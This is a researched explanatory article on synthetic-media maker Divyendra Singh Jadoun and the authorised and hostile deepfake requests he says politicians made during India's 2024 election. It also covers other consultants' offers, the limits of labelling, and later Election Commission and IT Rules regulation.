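# Divyendra Singh Jadoun's account of politicians seeking deepfakes in India's 2024 election

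## Jadoun's business and the political work it accepted

Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who makes synthetic video and audio in the Ajmer area of Rajasthan, in north-west India, told reporters in 2023 and 2024 that politicians and their agents kept asking him for deepfakes meant to deceive. He says his company refused.

The company accepted other political work, and reporters watched some of it being done. Jadoun based his refusals on a distinction between honest and dishonest uses of the same tools, and the work he accepted gives some idea of where he drew the line.

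### The election and the tools

India's 2024 general election filled 543 seats in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament. Voting ran in seven phases from 19 April to 1 June, and the Election Commission of India (2024) scheduled the count for 4 June. *General Election* (2024), published by the government's Press Information Bureau, put the electoral roll at 96.88 crore (968.8 million) people. Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) sought a third term, and the Indian National Congress led the main opposition alliance.

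That works out at about 1.8 million registered voters per seat, far more than any candidate can meet. India also has 22 official languages and thousands of regional dialects, which WIRED's *Indian Voters Are Being Bombarded With Millions of Deepfakes. Political Candidates Approve* (2024) gave as one reason politicians of all parties had taken up AI. Much campaigning reaches people through the messaging service WhatsApp, which Sky News said is simply the internet for many Indians. Joyojeet Pal, who studies technology and politics at the University of Michigan, told the broadcaster that YouTube had become at least as important. Hafiz Malik, an engineering professor at the university's Dearborn campus, pointed out in the South China Morning Post's *India's politics becomes an AI arms race as deepfakes threaten elections* that WhatsApp lacks the deepfake detection and alerts that Facebook and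 Twitter have.

A deepfake is video, image or audio made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. A voice clone is a synthetic copy of a person's voice that can speak any text. Jadoun's company sold authorised deepfakes, which are made with the consent of the politician shown or, if the politician is dead, of their party or family. A hostile deepfake shows a rival without consent, to damage them.

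### From student politics to Polymath

Jadoun came to AI from politics. In 2015, WIRED reported, he was elected Ajmer district president of the National Students Union of India, the youth wing of Congress, and two years later he became its general secretary for Rajasthan. He had dropped out of college, and the job wore him down. During the Covid lockdowns he began setting himself 30-day challenges, each to learn a new skill. In October 2020 he saw a Black Eyed Peas music video that put the band's faces into Indian action films, and he made deepfakes his next challenge. He opened an Instagram account called The Indian Deepfaker, aimed for 10,000 followers in a month, and posted parodies that he made with DeepFaceLab, a free face-swapping program. One put the cast of *Breaking Bad* in an Indian soap opera. He had little technical help. *Once A Student Politician, This Man Is Teaching How To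 Make Deepfakes* (Rizwan, 2023) reports that he learned from a Reddit community and a forum called Faceswap, and later from research papers.

Jadoun's parodies brought in paying customers. Netflix hired him for an internal tribute to an employee, and advertisers wanted him to make actors look younger. For a mattress commercial, he had to turn the actor Ayushmann Khurrana into a child. He would normally train a model on thousands of images, but he had only two unclear photographs. He explained in Open Magazine's *Living Dangerously with Deepfakes* that he wrote a new algorithm and fed it the same two pictures repeatedly until the face looked right. By mid-2023 he was also selling an online course in deepfake-making for $199 to $599. Some of its twenty students worked on his clients' projects.

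Rizwan's June 2023 article also mentions an early request from a political party that wanted a politician's Hindi speech in a regional language. Jadoun described cloning the voice and having it speak the translation, then altering the lips in the original video to match.

Indian campaigns had used lip-syncing of this kind before. WIRED credited Sagar Vishnoi, a political consultant, with the country's first high-profile authorised deepfake, a 44-second video from 2020 in which the BJP's Manoj Tiwari appeared to campaign in English and Haryanvi, neither of which he speaks. The video went out to 5,800 WhatsApp groups with no mention of AI. Vishnoi came across Jadoun's Instagram account in 2022 and became partners with him in April 2023.

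A deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused a national scandal that November. Afterwards, according to WIRED, Jadoun stopped making deepfakes for fun and concentrated on politics. By the spring of 2024 his firm, Polymath Synthetic Media Solutions, had a team of nine working on the ground floor of his house. It had made deepfakes for Prem Singh Tamang, chief minister of the state of Sikkim, and AI-generated campaign songs for several politicians. It had also recreated Y. S. Rajasekhara Reddy, a politician who died in 2009, to endorse his son, then chief minister of Andhra Pradesh.

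In Bloomberg News' *India Offers A Glimpse Into the Rise of Campaign Deep Fakes* (2024), Saritha Rai reports that Jadoun told her he was working for practically all the big parties. He also said he did not take commissions directly from candidates and preferred them to come through an agency, a contractor or a party. He does not seem to have followed this strictly, since Manoj Bhagat, a young Congress candidate, came to the office in person, ready to be cloned, on the day WIRED visited.

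### Cloning Shakti Singh Rathore

The job reporters saw most closely was for Shakti Singh Rathore, a 33-year-old BJP member in Ajmer. Rathore was one of the party's more than 18 million volunteers, not a candidate, and his task was to tell as many people as possible what Modi's programmes had done for them. WIRED and The New York Times' *How A.I. Tools Could Change India's Elections* (2024) both described the filming, and together they cover nearly every step.

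The work began with a recording session in front of a green screen. Jadoun told Rathore to look straight into the camera and move only his lips, because too much movement would spoil the model. WIRED reported that Rathore talked about election issues for 15 minutes while Jadoun asked questions from the side. The New York Times reported about five minutes of usable material. What Rathore said hardly mattered, since Jadoun needed his voice and face.

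Software then isolated Rathore's face in every frame and measured features such as the size of the face and lips and the direction of the gaze. Jadoun fed those measurements into AI models that learn to predict how the face moves, and ran them repeatedly, adjusting as he went. A separate program learned the cadence and intonation of the voice from the audio. Jadoun said that getting the face right and syncing the lips to the words often takes six to eight hours, and that the rest is largely automatic.

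The main message is the same in every video, but each one greets its recipient by name. The operator supplies a list of names, and the software makes a copy of the video for each, with the cloned voice speaking the name and the lips moving to match. In one demonstration, the software produced about 20 greetings in four minutes. Jadoun said the team could make up to 10,000 videos a day, with rented graphics processors for bigger jobs.

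Rathore showed WIRED an app called SARAL, which BJP workers use to log their activities. It gave him details of thousands of local people who had benefited from government schemes. He said the data came "from the party". WIRED called a party's access to such records a grey area.

Finally, the messages went to voters' phones as WhatsApp videos and as calls in Rathore's voice. WIRED reported a target of 300,000 potential voters around Ajmer. Rathore told The New York Times that he had personally paid roughly $24,000 for messages to some 1.2 million people, and that he also received information about who had not picked up. At 10,000 videos a day, making one for each person would take four months, so most of them probably got a call, unless Jadoun rented a good deal of extra computing power.

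Jadoun wanted voters to be able to hold a conversation during the calls. The system he was building would turn the voter's speech into text, use a large language model from the French company Mistral to draft a reply, and read the reply aloud in the politician's cloned voice. He told Sky News that it would ask people about problems in their area, and that parties could then sort the transcripts and use them to write manifestos.

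Jadoun's two-way voice agent worked badly. In the demonstration that WIRED's reporters saw in April 2024, it replied late, mispronounced words in an anglicised way and invented content, and at one point it repeated a single phrase whatever the question. Trials on real voters went no better. Jadoun said that in one call the voice was so loud that "it felt like someone was screaming". He was more upbeat in Outlook's *The Rise of AI Deception in Elections*, which reports that the delay was down to about 300 milliseconds and that support for over 100 Indian languages was on the way, though the only deployment was a test in one small block of Rajasthan. He told Shukla (2024), in *The Era of AI-Generated Election Campaigning is Underway in India*, that two-way agents were "a hundred times more dangerous than deepfakes" and that if his team could build one, anyone could.

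### Prices and production times

Polymath charged 125,000 rupees ($1,500) for a digital avatar and 60,000 rupees ($720) for a voice clone, according to WIRED, well below the rates of the big political consultancies. Delivery cost extra. Dawn's *Ghost in the machine* (2024) put the price of sending content over WhatsApp to as many as 400,000 people at 100,000 rupees ($1,200).

Most of Rathore's $24,000 appears to have gone on phone calls. At those prices, an avatar and a voice clone together cost $2,220, less than a tenth of the total. Spread over 1.2 million people, the $24,000 comes to about 1.7 rupees each, close to the two rupees per personalised call that Sumit Savara, another consultant selling AI calls in Rajasthan, quoted to Outlook. The New York Times did not report how much of the money went to Jadoun.

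WIRED reported that Polymath had delivered five AI campaigns by May 2024, for a total of $55,000. A month earlier, Jadoun had told The New York Times that he had taken on 14 of 200 political requests. Both figures can be right if some of the 14 were small jobs or still unfinished. Either way, Polymath was a small firm. WIRED valued the Indian market for authorised deepfakes at $60 million, more than a thousand times what Polymath had earned from the five campaigns. Jadoun was much better known to the foreign press than his share of the market would suggest, and he saw only part of the demand.

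Jadoun told almost every interviewer how fast production had become, but his figure for how long a video used to take varied. It was 15 days in the South China Morning Post, seven in Shukla's article, and 10 to 12 in *Could deepfakes influence the result of the world's biggest election?* (Hancorn, 2024). His description of the current process barely changed. A video now took under three minutes, cost less than five dollars, and required no knowledge of coding.

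These comparisons mix two products. The three-minute version is a face swap, which anyone can make on a website with one photograph and a target video. Rathore's avatar took hours of adjustment, and Rai reported that training a model for personalised videos took from a few days to a week. So the cost fell most for crude face swaps, which people can make without hiring Jadoun.

### Party workers or voters

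In the months before the campaign, Jadoun described a narrower range of political work than reporters later saw. He told Open Magazine in December 2023 that he made sure his campaign deepfakes addressed party workers, not voters. A typical job would add a short fabricated opening, greeting the worker by name, to a real video of a leader. Asked whether that was still a deception, he said the worker would usually know the greeting was artificial and might like to keep it anyway, as encouragement.

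He said much the same in January 2024, when he told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that the videos would go to party workers with a watermark showing that AI had made them, "so there is no misunderstanding". But in the same interview he also said the videos could have an impact because hundreds of thousands of workers would forward them to friends and family. Those people are voters, and they have less reason than a party worker to know how the greeting was made.

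By April he was preparing Rathore's messages, which went straight to voters and asked them to vote for the BJP. The start-up may simply have widened its business as orders came in. The accounts of the 2023 state elections are harder to explain. Context reported that Jadoun had declined to make deepfake campaign videos for them. About two months later, the South China Morning Post reported that his company had cloned the voice of Ashok Gehlot, the Congress leader in Rajasthan, for WhatsApp messages that addressed voters by name before that state's November vote. A voice message is not a video, so both reports could be true. But if the South China Morning Post is right, Polymath was already helping a politician address voters when Jadoun told Open Magazine that it did not.

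He was more consistent about labelling. He told The New York Times in April and Pasricha (2024), in *AI, deepfakes, social media influencers*, in May that his videos carried the words "A.I. generated" and his chatbots announced that their voices were artificial. He had also joined two other start-ups in signing a manifesto on ethical AI. The labels did not always work. Narendra Singh Bhati, who owns resorts in Rajasthan, got one of the Rathore calls. The New York Times reported that the script made clear the voice was AI-generated, but Bhati did not realise it and said goodbye to Rathore at the end. In WIRED's demonstration, the agent identified itself as "Rathore's AI avatar", but in English, which a voter who speaks only Hindi would be unlikely to understand. Jadoun told Outlook that a message at the start of the call was the only thing the company could do.

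Sam Gregory, executive director of the human rights nonprofit Witness, objected to all such calls. The politician has consented, but the voter has not, and may believe that a local leader is calling personally. "Delightingly deceiving voters doesn't excuse the deception," Gregory told WIRED. An effective label would answer most of this objection, since a voter who knows the voice is synthetic has not been fooled, but it would presumably also make the call less appealing. Rathore's reason for buying the calls was that people used to hang up on party representatives but now stayed on the line when they heard a local leader's voice say their name.

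Jadoun told Rebelo (2024), in *Deepfakes Underwhelm As Political Parties Rely On Cheap AI Voice Clones*, that he stopped taking political projects after the second phase of polling, on 26 April, because of ethical concerns about what parties were asking for. Rajasthan finished voting that day.

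## What Jadoun said politicians asked for

Jadoun said most of the political work he turned down was for hostile deepfakes. Clients wanted a rival's face put in a damaging video, or a rival's voice cloned to say something he or she never said. At least one wanted a fake that would help him disown a genuine recording of himself. This account relies on what Jadoun told outlets other than Al Jazeera, which also interviewed him.

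### Fakes of a rival

The fullest list of requests appeared in a Washington Post article that the Sun Journal reprinted in April 2024, about a week into the voting. It reported that candidates had asked Jadoun to put challengers' faces onto pornographic images and to fake audio of competitors making gaffes on the campaign trail.

Jadoun was receiving requests for pornography before the campaign. Bhutia (2023), in *From political campaigns, advertisements and scams to creators for hire*, an article for Open Magazine, reported that political clients often asked him for deepfake sex videos. A few requests came from abroad, including one from someone in an African country who wanted a deepfake of his rival.

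In May 2024 Jadoun described the face swaps in vaguer terms. He told Sky News that clients wanted a leader's face in "some controversial video that might harm his image". He spoke to Pasricha of pasting an opponent's face onto a controversial comment the opponent had never made. Either description could cover anything from a sex tape to someone else's inflammatory speech.

A voice clone needs only a sample of the rival's speech, which any politician supplies in public, while a face swap needs existing footage of another person doing or saying the damaging thing. Jadoun told Hancorn that anybody's voice could be cloned "in just five to 10 seconds". Fake audio is also harder to disprove. Sam Gregory of Witness told WIRED that a checker can often trace the original of an altered video and see what has changed, but that there may be no original to find for audio. Jadoun never said whether clients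 asked more often for face swaps or voice clones.

Jadoun told Hancorn that the clients wanted the fakes to reach "people who are confused" and had little interest in voters already attached to a party. This fits his remark to Dawn that people tend to fact-check only videos that contradict what they already believe. A politician's committed opponents would accept a damaging fake without checking it, but they would not have voted for that politician anyway.

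Two other reports describe similar requests, though neither adds much independent support. The BBC's *AI and deepfakes blur reality in India elections* reported that politicians had asked for pornographic imagery and for altered video and audio of their rivals, but didn't say which of the makers it interviewed had received the requests. Index on Censorship's *How artificial intelligence is influencing elections in India* (2024) closely paraphrases the Washington Post article's three examples, in the same order. Its reporter spoke to Jadoun, who told the magazine "We refuse all such requests", but he may not have repeated the examples in that interview.

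### Fakes of the client's own candidate

The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. It grows as the public learns what AI can do, because denials that once would have sounded absurd become believable. Even the police could not always tell whether a recording was real or a deepfake. WIRED reported that three plainclothes officers came to Jadoun for help with a Hindi audio clip of a politician.

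A politician can try to discredit a genuine recording simply by denying that it is real. Jadoun says some clients wanted him to fabricate evidence to support such a denial, though the details of his account vary between interviews.

Jadoun gave his earliest and most specific account to Bhutia. He said that a few months before December 2023 he got a call from "a political guy from another state". The caller had learned that a rival was about to release a sex video of him, and he asked Jadoun for a copy with another man's face in place of his own. Once both versions were in circulation, the caller could say that the copy was the original and that somebody had pasted his face onto it. Jadoun laughed as he told the story and said he got a lot of requests, "but that was new even for me".

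In May 2024, the BBC quoted Jadoun as saying he was "once asked to make an original look like a deepfake", because the original would make a politician look bad if it spread. He added that the politician's team wanted "a deepfake that they could pass off as the original". These are different requests. The first could mean adding flaws to the genuine video until viewers distrust it. The second is what the caller in Bhutia's article wanted, though the BBC's account mentions neither a caller nor a sex video.

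New Lines Magazine's *AI and Deepfakes Played a Big Role in India's Elections*, published after the vote, says the request came from one client, who wanted to turn a real but problematic video of a candidate into a convincing deepfake in order to discredit allegations.

The Washington Post article describes a different request. "Some campaigns" had asked for low-quality fake videos of their own candidate, which they could release to cast doubt on any damning real video that came out during the election. The campaign would put out recognisable fakes before there was any recording to disown, so that if a real video surfaced later, voters would already know that fakes of the candidate were going round. The fakes have to be bad for this to work, whereas the man in the sex video needed a convincing one.

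These accounts may or may not describe the same event. Bhutia, the BBC and New Lines Magazine each describe a single client with a genuine video to explain away, so Jadoun may have been retelling one phone call and leaving out the embarrassing part. The requests in the Washington Post article are harder to match to that call. They could be separate approaches during the campaign, or the newspaper could have generalised from one story.

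Jadoun's comments to Sky News are weak evidence against a wave of requests for bad fakes of campaigns' own candidates. He said the unethical requests since October or November 2023 were of "two kinds", face swaps and voice clones of opponents. The call in Bhutia's article probably came before that period. If several campaigns had asked for bad fakes of their own candidates since then, he would probably have mentioned them, though he may have simplified his answer for a broadcaster. His interviews are fairly good evidence of one such request but rather weak evidence of several.

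### How the requests arrived

WIRED reported that the requests for hostile deepfakes came from international WhatsApp numbers and from burner accounts (throwaway accounts that hide their owner) on Instagram and Telegram. Jadoun similarly told Hancorn that organisations would make contact through a fake WhatsApp number or Instagram account, then ask to move the conversation somewhere more closed, such as Telegram.

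People who approach a supplier this way are trying to stay anonymous, and they seem to have succeeded. A supplier who receives a request for a fake of a particular candidate learns who the target is, but not who sent it. The sender might be the opposing candidate, an aide acting alone, a consultant hoping to sell the finished video to a party, a rival within the target's own party, or a reporter posing as a buyer. A foreign number proves little about where the sender is, since a person in India can use one, though at least one of Jadoun's enquirers apparently did live abroad.

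Jadoun told Index on Censorship that even senders who were open about the job were usually PR agencies or political consultants acting for a party. An agency may be following the party's instructions or trying out its own idea, and the party can disown the agency either way.

The Washington Post article says "candidates" asked for these things, but the channels through which the requests came don't establish that. Either Jadoun had evidence of the clients' identities that he did not describe to reporters, or he or the newspaper inferred who the client was from who the target was. The man in the sex video is an exception, because anyone who wants his own face replaced has to show it to the deepfake maker eventually. Jadoun was therefore in a better position to know who that man was, but he did not tell Bhutia the man's name or party.

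He did not single out any party in the other interviews either, and told Index on Censorship that he knew of no party that had not approached him. He had a commercial reason to be discreet, because the people sending hostile requests may have belonged to organisations that were buying his authorised deepfakes.

### How many requests

Jadoun gave a figure to almost anyone who asked, but the figures were for different things. Zaffar and Abdulla (2024), in *Deepfakes have penetrated India's general election*, quote him on the number of "assignments", while other reporters give the number of requests, messages or politicians.

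| Date | Source | Figure | What it counts | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 April 2024 | The New York Times | 200 received, 14 accepted | Requests from parties and politicians | From early 2024 |
| Late April 2024 | Washington Post, in the Sun Journal | Hundreds, more than half asking for "unethical" things | Politicians | As voting began |
| May 2024 | Sky News | 45 to 50% unethical | Requests | From October or November 2023 |
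| 21 May 2024 | Zaffar and Abdulla | 50% refused | Assignments | Not stated |
| May 2024 | WIRED | More than 250 | Messages asking for hostile deepfakes | Not stated |
| After the vote, 2024 | New Lines Magazine | Almost 50 to 70 refused | "Unsavory" requests | From 2023 |

One politician can send several messages, or make several requests through different agencies. An assignment sounds like a job that has moved past a first enquiry. The share of requests that were unethical may differ from the share Jadoun refused, because a company also turns down work for other reasons.

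Some of Jadoun's figures are consistent with each other. If the 250 messages WIRED reported were the 45 to 50% he described to Sky News, he would have received between 500 (250 ÷ 0.50) and about 556 (250 ÷ 0.45) requests in total, which agrees with "hundreds of politicians". This check is rough because it treats each message as a separate request, and it doesn't confirm the figures because they all come from Jadoun.

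The New York Times figure is well below that total. Its count starts in 2024, so the missing 300 or more requests would have to have come in late 2023 or in the weeks after the article appeared. If half of the 200 requests were unethical, Jadoun could have accepted about 100 in good conscience, but he took only 14. The other 86 or so presumably fell through over price, timing or capacity, or were still under discussion. On that assumption, ethics was not the reason for nearly half of the requests he did not accept in those months, and "refused" may be too strong a word for some of them.

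New Lines Magazine's figure is the hardest to reconcile with the rest. It is the latest and covers a longer period than most, so it should be the largest, yet it is between a fifth and a little over a quarter of WIRED's. Each would-be client may have sent four or five messages, or Jadoun may have ignored most of the anonymous ones and counted as refusals only the conversations that reached a proposal. He may also have been guessing.

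The proportion Jadoun gave varied less than his counts. He put it at about half in three interviews within roughly a month. But people also tend to say half when they haven't kept a tally, and none of these articles mentions him keeping one.

The proportion also depends on what Jadoun regards as unethical. He told Dawn that there was a "very thin line" and that "sometimes even we get confused". According to New Lines Magazine, the work he considers ethical includes authorised translations, chatbots, and dead leaders who appear to comment on current candidates. Someone who objects to putting new words in a dead politician's mouth would count a larger share of the requests as unethical. Satire is also hard to classify. Dawn described an AI video, posted by a leader of the BJP's youth wing, in which the arrested opposition politician Arvind Kejriwal sings a Bollywood song behind bars. Kejriwal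 did not consent and the video was meant to hurt him, but few viewers would have taken it for real footage. It is unclear whether Jadoun would have considered a request for it unethical.

The requests Jadoun received also can't represent demand across India. He told Hancorn that parties also make deepfakes with in-house teams, and those parties had no need to contact him. His name for himself, The Indian Deepfaker, probably attracts a disproportionate share of people looking for a deepfake. Some buyers may have stopped asking him after months of interviews about his refusals. These biases would skew an estimate of demand in different directions, and nobody has measured any of them.

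### Jadoun as a witness

Jadoun was well placed to know what buyers wanted. He had political contacts from his student days and a public profile that brought strangers to him, and reporters who visited his office saw that politicians did hire him. His description of the hostile requests also stayed consistent. He described requests to fake a rival's face and voice in interviews throughout the spring of 2024, and he had already mentioned requests for sexual content in December 2023, before most of the foreign press had heard of him.

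Jadoun's consistency is weaker evidence than it looks, because he is one source however many reporters he speaks to, and the consistency may partly come from practice. His accounts to Sky News and Pasricha are so alike, down to the opponent being made to say something "he has never said", that he had evidently given the answer before.

He also gained from the attention, because a story about hundreds of politicians seeking his services is good advertising for a firm with nine staff. By late May, according to Shukla, Jadoun was making headlines in outlets including The Washington Post, The New York Times, the BBC and the technology site Rest of World. WIRED described his lifelong knack for self-promotion and reported that he showed off the nondisclosure agreement on Instagram when Netflix hired him.

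Jadoun had as much reason to look scrupulous as to look popular. Many of his Instagram followers suspected him of making the Rashmika Mandanna deepfake because he had worked with her face before. His firm was also hoping to sell personalised videos in the United States, and a client had pitched his work to the team of Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian Conservative leader. Foreign parties would want a supplier with a clean reputation. His partner, Sagar Vishnoi, was developing paid workshops and teaching law enforcement how to counter deepfakes, and such training is easier to sell when people are worried about deepfakes.

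Jadoun has reason to inflate the number of requests to gain publicity, and to overstate how firmly he refused them to protect his reputation. He has little reason to invent the kinds of request, which are what one would expect people to ask of a deepfake maker. His story of the sex video is a little more believable because it is less predictable and he told it as a joke rather than a warning.

No reporter says in these articles that they saw the messages, or names a client whom Jadoun refused. WIRED attributes the figure of 250 to him alone, although its reporters spent an afternoon in the office, where he could have shown them his phone. He may have offered to, or they may have looked and not reported it. A few redacted screenshots would have settled whether such messages existed, but not who sent them. The refusals are harder to check because a job that Jadoun turned down produces no video,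 and a client could confirm a refusal only by admitting to the request.

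## Whether other makers took such work, and what restrained them

Jadoun told The Washington Post, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, that he expected plenty of consultants to take work he turned down. He also told Index on Censorship he was not sure every agency had "such filters". Both remarks were guesses about competitors. Two Indian news organisations had already looked into the trade in late 2023, one by interviewing consultants who asked for anonymity and the other by sending a reporter undercover.

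### Consultants who spoke anonymously

Outlook Business' *Deepfake Elections* drew on interviews with almost a dozen people at political consultancies in November 2023, when five states were about to vote or already voting. Between them they worked for all the major parties. One consultant working on the Telangana election said campaigners used deepfakes both to make their own candidate look good and to spread misinformation about opponents. The consultant admitted using one against an opponent the previous week, and claimed to know what the opposing candidates were doing too. The consultant said nobody would make it public because "everyone's hands are dirty".

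The fakes went out mainly through WhatsApp groups. A second consultant, a veteran of four state elections, said control of a group with 250 members from one constituency usually cost about 5,000 rupees in rural areas. That is 20 rupees a member, roughly 12 times what Rathore paid per person, though a campaign can use a group more than once. Campaigns also set up their own groups and sorted them by how gullible they thought the members were. The worst material went to these groups, including images of women candidates drinking and of men as womanisers. A third consultant said a fake might eventually reach Instagram or X, but by the time anyone reported it there, it had already circulated in hundreds of WhatsApp groups.

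The speakers said they feared trouble at work or harassment from political parties, a believable reason for staying anonymous. Unlike Jadoun, they could not gain publicity from the interview. But an anonymous speaker can exaggerate without consequence, and the Telangana consultant did not name the opponent, show the video or say who had made it. Some of the material may not have involved AI. The second consultant spoke of "morphed images", a phrase that also covers cheapfakes (misleading media made by ordinary editing, cropping or false captions).

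Even so, the interviews support Jadoun on something he could not have seen himself. They also took place before most of the interviews he gave, so the consultants were probably not repeating his story.

### India Today's undercover meetings

A month later, India Today (2023) reported on an undercover reporter's meetings with three firms in and around Delhi. Hizbullah (2023) presented the first part on 27 December in *Netas On Target Of Deepfake!* ("neta" is Hindi for a politician). The article does not state the reporter's cover story, but the firms quoted prices per candidate and asked for approval of strategy and content, so they evidently thought the reporter was buying for a campaign.

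According to India Today, Rohit Pal, founder of The Digital Publicity in Noida, offered to make opposing candidates look foolish, to produce fake intimate videos of them and to fabricate "leaked" phone calls. He would ask the client when to release the material, and would hide where the uploads came from. He wanted 500,000 rupees (about $6,000) per candidate for a month, preferably in cash. He estimated that the software subscriptions cost 2,000 to 2,500 rupees, so his fee was at least 200 times that, though it also covered running the campaign.

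Rohit Kumar, a political manager at Obiyan Infotech in New Delhi, described altering a line in a rival's speech while keeping the rival's voice. He said parties' demand for such material was very high, but admitted that no survey had measured its effect on votes. He did not seem worried about the law, saying, "Legality and catching are two different things."

The evidence about the third firm, Merakii Group, is weaker. When the reporter brought up AI-generated videos, Prithavi Raj Kasana, one of its directors, replied, "Look, it's a legal offence." Another director, Bhagyashree Singh, said it had to be done. The firm then sent a proposal for 11 candidates at 3 million rupees (about $36,000), which included AI-driven videos for "political hammering". In the remarks India Today quotes, neither director offers to fake a rival's face or voice. "Hammering" could mean deepfakes or attack advertisements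 with AI-made pictures. Kasana's remark about the law suggests that he, at least, thought the question was about something illicit.

India Today's reporter received offers, prices and a written proposal, but the article does not report that any of the firms made a fake. Kumar said "We removed one line and added something else", which sounds like a past job, but he gave no details and may have been explaining how the technique works. People selling a service to a stranger tend to overstate what they can do, and nobody tested Pal's claim that ordinary viewers could not spot his fakes. The article includes no response from the firms to its findings.

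India Today also doesn't say how many firms turned its reporter away, so its report can't establish what share of the trade would take hostile work. But by its account, at least two firms offered such work to someone they had just met, about four months before Jadoun made his prediction.

### The AI Incident Database listing

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, covers this investigation in *Incident 668*. The entry names Jadoun's business, The Indian Deepfaker, alongside the three firms, and lists it first among the alleged developers of technology that harmed candidates and voters. Its only source is the India Today article.

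That article does not mention Jadoun, The Indian Deepfaker or Polymath, so it does not support the listing.

The most likely explanation is a clerical mistake. According to the editor's note, the editor separated this incident, which concerns outright deceit, from a similar one about voter outreach. The New York Times article about Jadoun's outreach work and the India Today article are reports 3822 and 3823 in the database, so his company's name may have stayed on the wrong entry when the editor divided the material. The page also includes a reader's submission, marked "unreviewed", with the text of WIRED's article on Jadoun. But WIRED reported that he refused hostile work, and did not accuse him of making any.

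India Today could conceivably have mentioned Jadoun in a later part of its series, but the database does not cite any later part. His absence from an article does not clear him either, so the listing adds no evidence about what he did.

### What held makers back in 2024

Jadoun told The Washington Post that only "our ethics" kept his company from making unethical deepfakes. His history suggests he also feared for his reputation.

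In November 2023, a deepfake put the actress Rashmika Mandanna's face on a video of Zara Patel, a British influencer. Modi gave a speech about the misuse of deepfakes, and the police received a complaint. Jadoun's followers suspected him because he had worked with Mandanna's face before, including making her look younger for a tea advertisement, as Open Magazine reported. When the plainclothes officers came for help with an audio clip, he briefly feared they had come about Mandanna. WIRED gave the episode as part of the reason he was so firm about not spreading misinformation. The controversy also put on hold his advanced discussions about greeting videos for party workers.

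A scandal like this restrains a maker who works under a well-known name much more than it restrains a consultant nobody can identify or a firm that offers to disguise its uploads.

Jadoun also signed a pledge, the "Ethical AI Coalition Manifesto", which Polymath issued with two other start-ups, Dubverse and Muonium AI, shortly before he filmed Rathore. Majumdar (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence has a starring role in India’s 18th General Elections*, describes it as a response to a March 2024 government advisory that told technology companies to get permission before releasing unreliable AI tools. The government soon exempted start-ups, and Shukla pointed out that the advisory had no statutory force. The signatories committed to protecting data privacy and preventing the use of AI to manipulate elections or spread misinformation.

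Neither Majumdar nor Shukla mentions an inspector, a complaints procedure or a penalty for breaking the pledge. Each company apparently decided for itself what counted as harmful. Muonium's founder, Senthil Nayagam, had made a video of the dead Tamil leader M. Karunanidhi, and his use of a dead singer's voice was the subject of a legal dispute. Clients could learn from the manifesto what to expect from three firms, but they could still hire another.

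In February 2024, 15 organisations and more than 200 individuals asked political parties to commit publicly to not making deceptive synthetic media. None did, as Waghre recorded in *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India* (2026).

Jadoun complained in The Christian Science Monitor's *Could TikTok hoaxes tip upcoming South Asian elections?* that there were "no guidelines on deepfakes". India had no law specifically on deepfakes, but general criminal law applied to them. The Information Technology Act of 2000 makes it an offence to publish or transmit sexually explicit material electronically, which would cover a pornographic face swap even if it was sent over WhatsApp. Faking a rival could also lead to legal trouble. Defamation is a crime in India, and during the campaign the police arrested two people over a doctored video of the home minister.

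The difficulty was finding whoever had made or ordered a deepfake, which is presumably what Kumar meant about "catching". Chaitanya Rohilla, a Delhi lawyer, had asked the Delhi High Court to restrict access to websites that produce deepfakes. He told Index on Censorship that the Act could not cope with such fast-changing technology. The magazine reported that the courts had refused to intervene.

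On 6 May 2024, the Election Commission of India told parties not to publish or circulate deepfakes. Two of the seven phases of voting were over by then, and Jadoun says he had stopped taking political projects ten days earlier. If a deepfake came to a party's notice, the party had to take down the post within three hours and "identify and warn the responsible person within the party", according to a PTI report carried by LatestLY. The Commission did not define what counted as notice or set up a way to give it.

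The directive would have had little effect on private commissions, because it did not apply to makers and a party can delete its own post but not the copies in other people's WhatsApp groups. Three hours is also a long time if, as Outlook Business's third consultant said, the groups were the real target and the public post an afterthought. Candidates did have to declare their genuine social media accounts when they filed their nominations, according to Chief Electoral Officer, Delhi's *Social Media fake news and hate speech* (2024). This helps officials monitor those accounts, but a hostile fake is more likely to come from elsewhere.

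### Election rules since 2024

The Commission has since issued two more advisories. In January 2025 it asked parties to label synthetic campaign material. On 24 October 2025 it required the label to cover at least 10% of the visible display area, and the caption or metadata (information stored inside the file) to name whoever generated the content. Parties must also keep records of all their AI-generated material, including creator details and timestamps, as Storyboard18's *ECI cracks down on Deepfakes, mandates labeling of AI generated election campaign* reported. The advisory stays in force for all elections until further orders, according to Business Today's *ECI mandates clear labelling of AI-generated content in political campaigns* (2025).

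These rules suit authorised deepfakes reasonably well. They would have required Rathore's videos to name Polymath and the BJP to keep a record of who made them. For audio, the label must take up the first 10% of the running time, a rule that Deccan Chronicle's *Conditions For AI Generated Content For Polls* reported again before the 2026 assembly elections. In a 30-second call, the label would last three seconds, and a voter surprised to hear from a local leader could easily miss it.

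The October advisory also bans content that misrepresents a person's identity, appearance or voice without consent in a way that could mislead voters, which covers hostile deepfakes. But the duty to remove such material applies to official party accounts, and each party is relied on to record its own violations. When an agency orders the deepfake, as Jadoun said was usual, the party may have no violation to record.

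The Commission has shown little interest in enforcing its advisories, even where the evidence is public. On the eve of voting in Maharashtra's state election in November 2024, the BJP's official account posted what it called leaked audio implicating a member of a rival party and others in a scam. Waghre cited analyses by two fact-checking organisations suggesting that at least three of the clips were AI-generated. In January 2026 the posts were still up, and he found no public evidence that the Commission had acted.

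### What platforms must do

In October 2025, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published draft amendments to the IT Rules, which govern how online intermediaries, such as social media platforms and messaging services, handle their users' content. It issued the final amendments on 10 February 2026, and they took effect on 20 February.

The final rules, as LawChakra quotes them, cover audio, images and video that a computer has created or altered so that they appear "real, authentic or true" and are likely to pass for a real person or event. The definition applies regardless of consent, so it covers Polymath's authorised work as well as hostile deepfakes. It might not cover the deliberately bad fakes that some campaigns reportedly wanted of their own candidates, since those are meant to look false.

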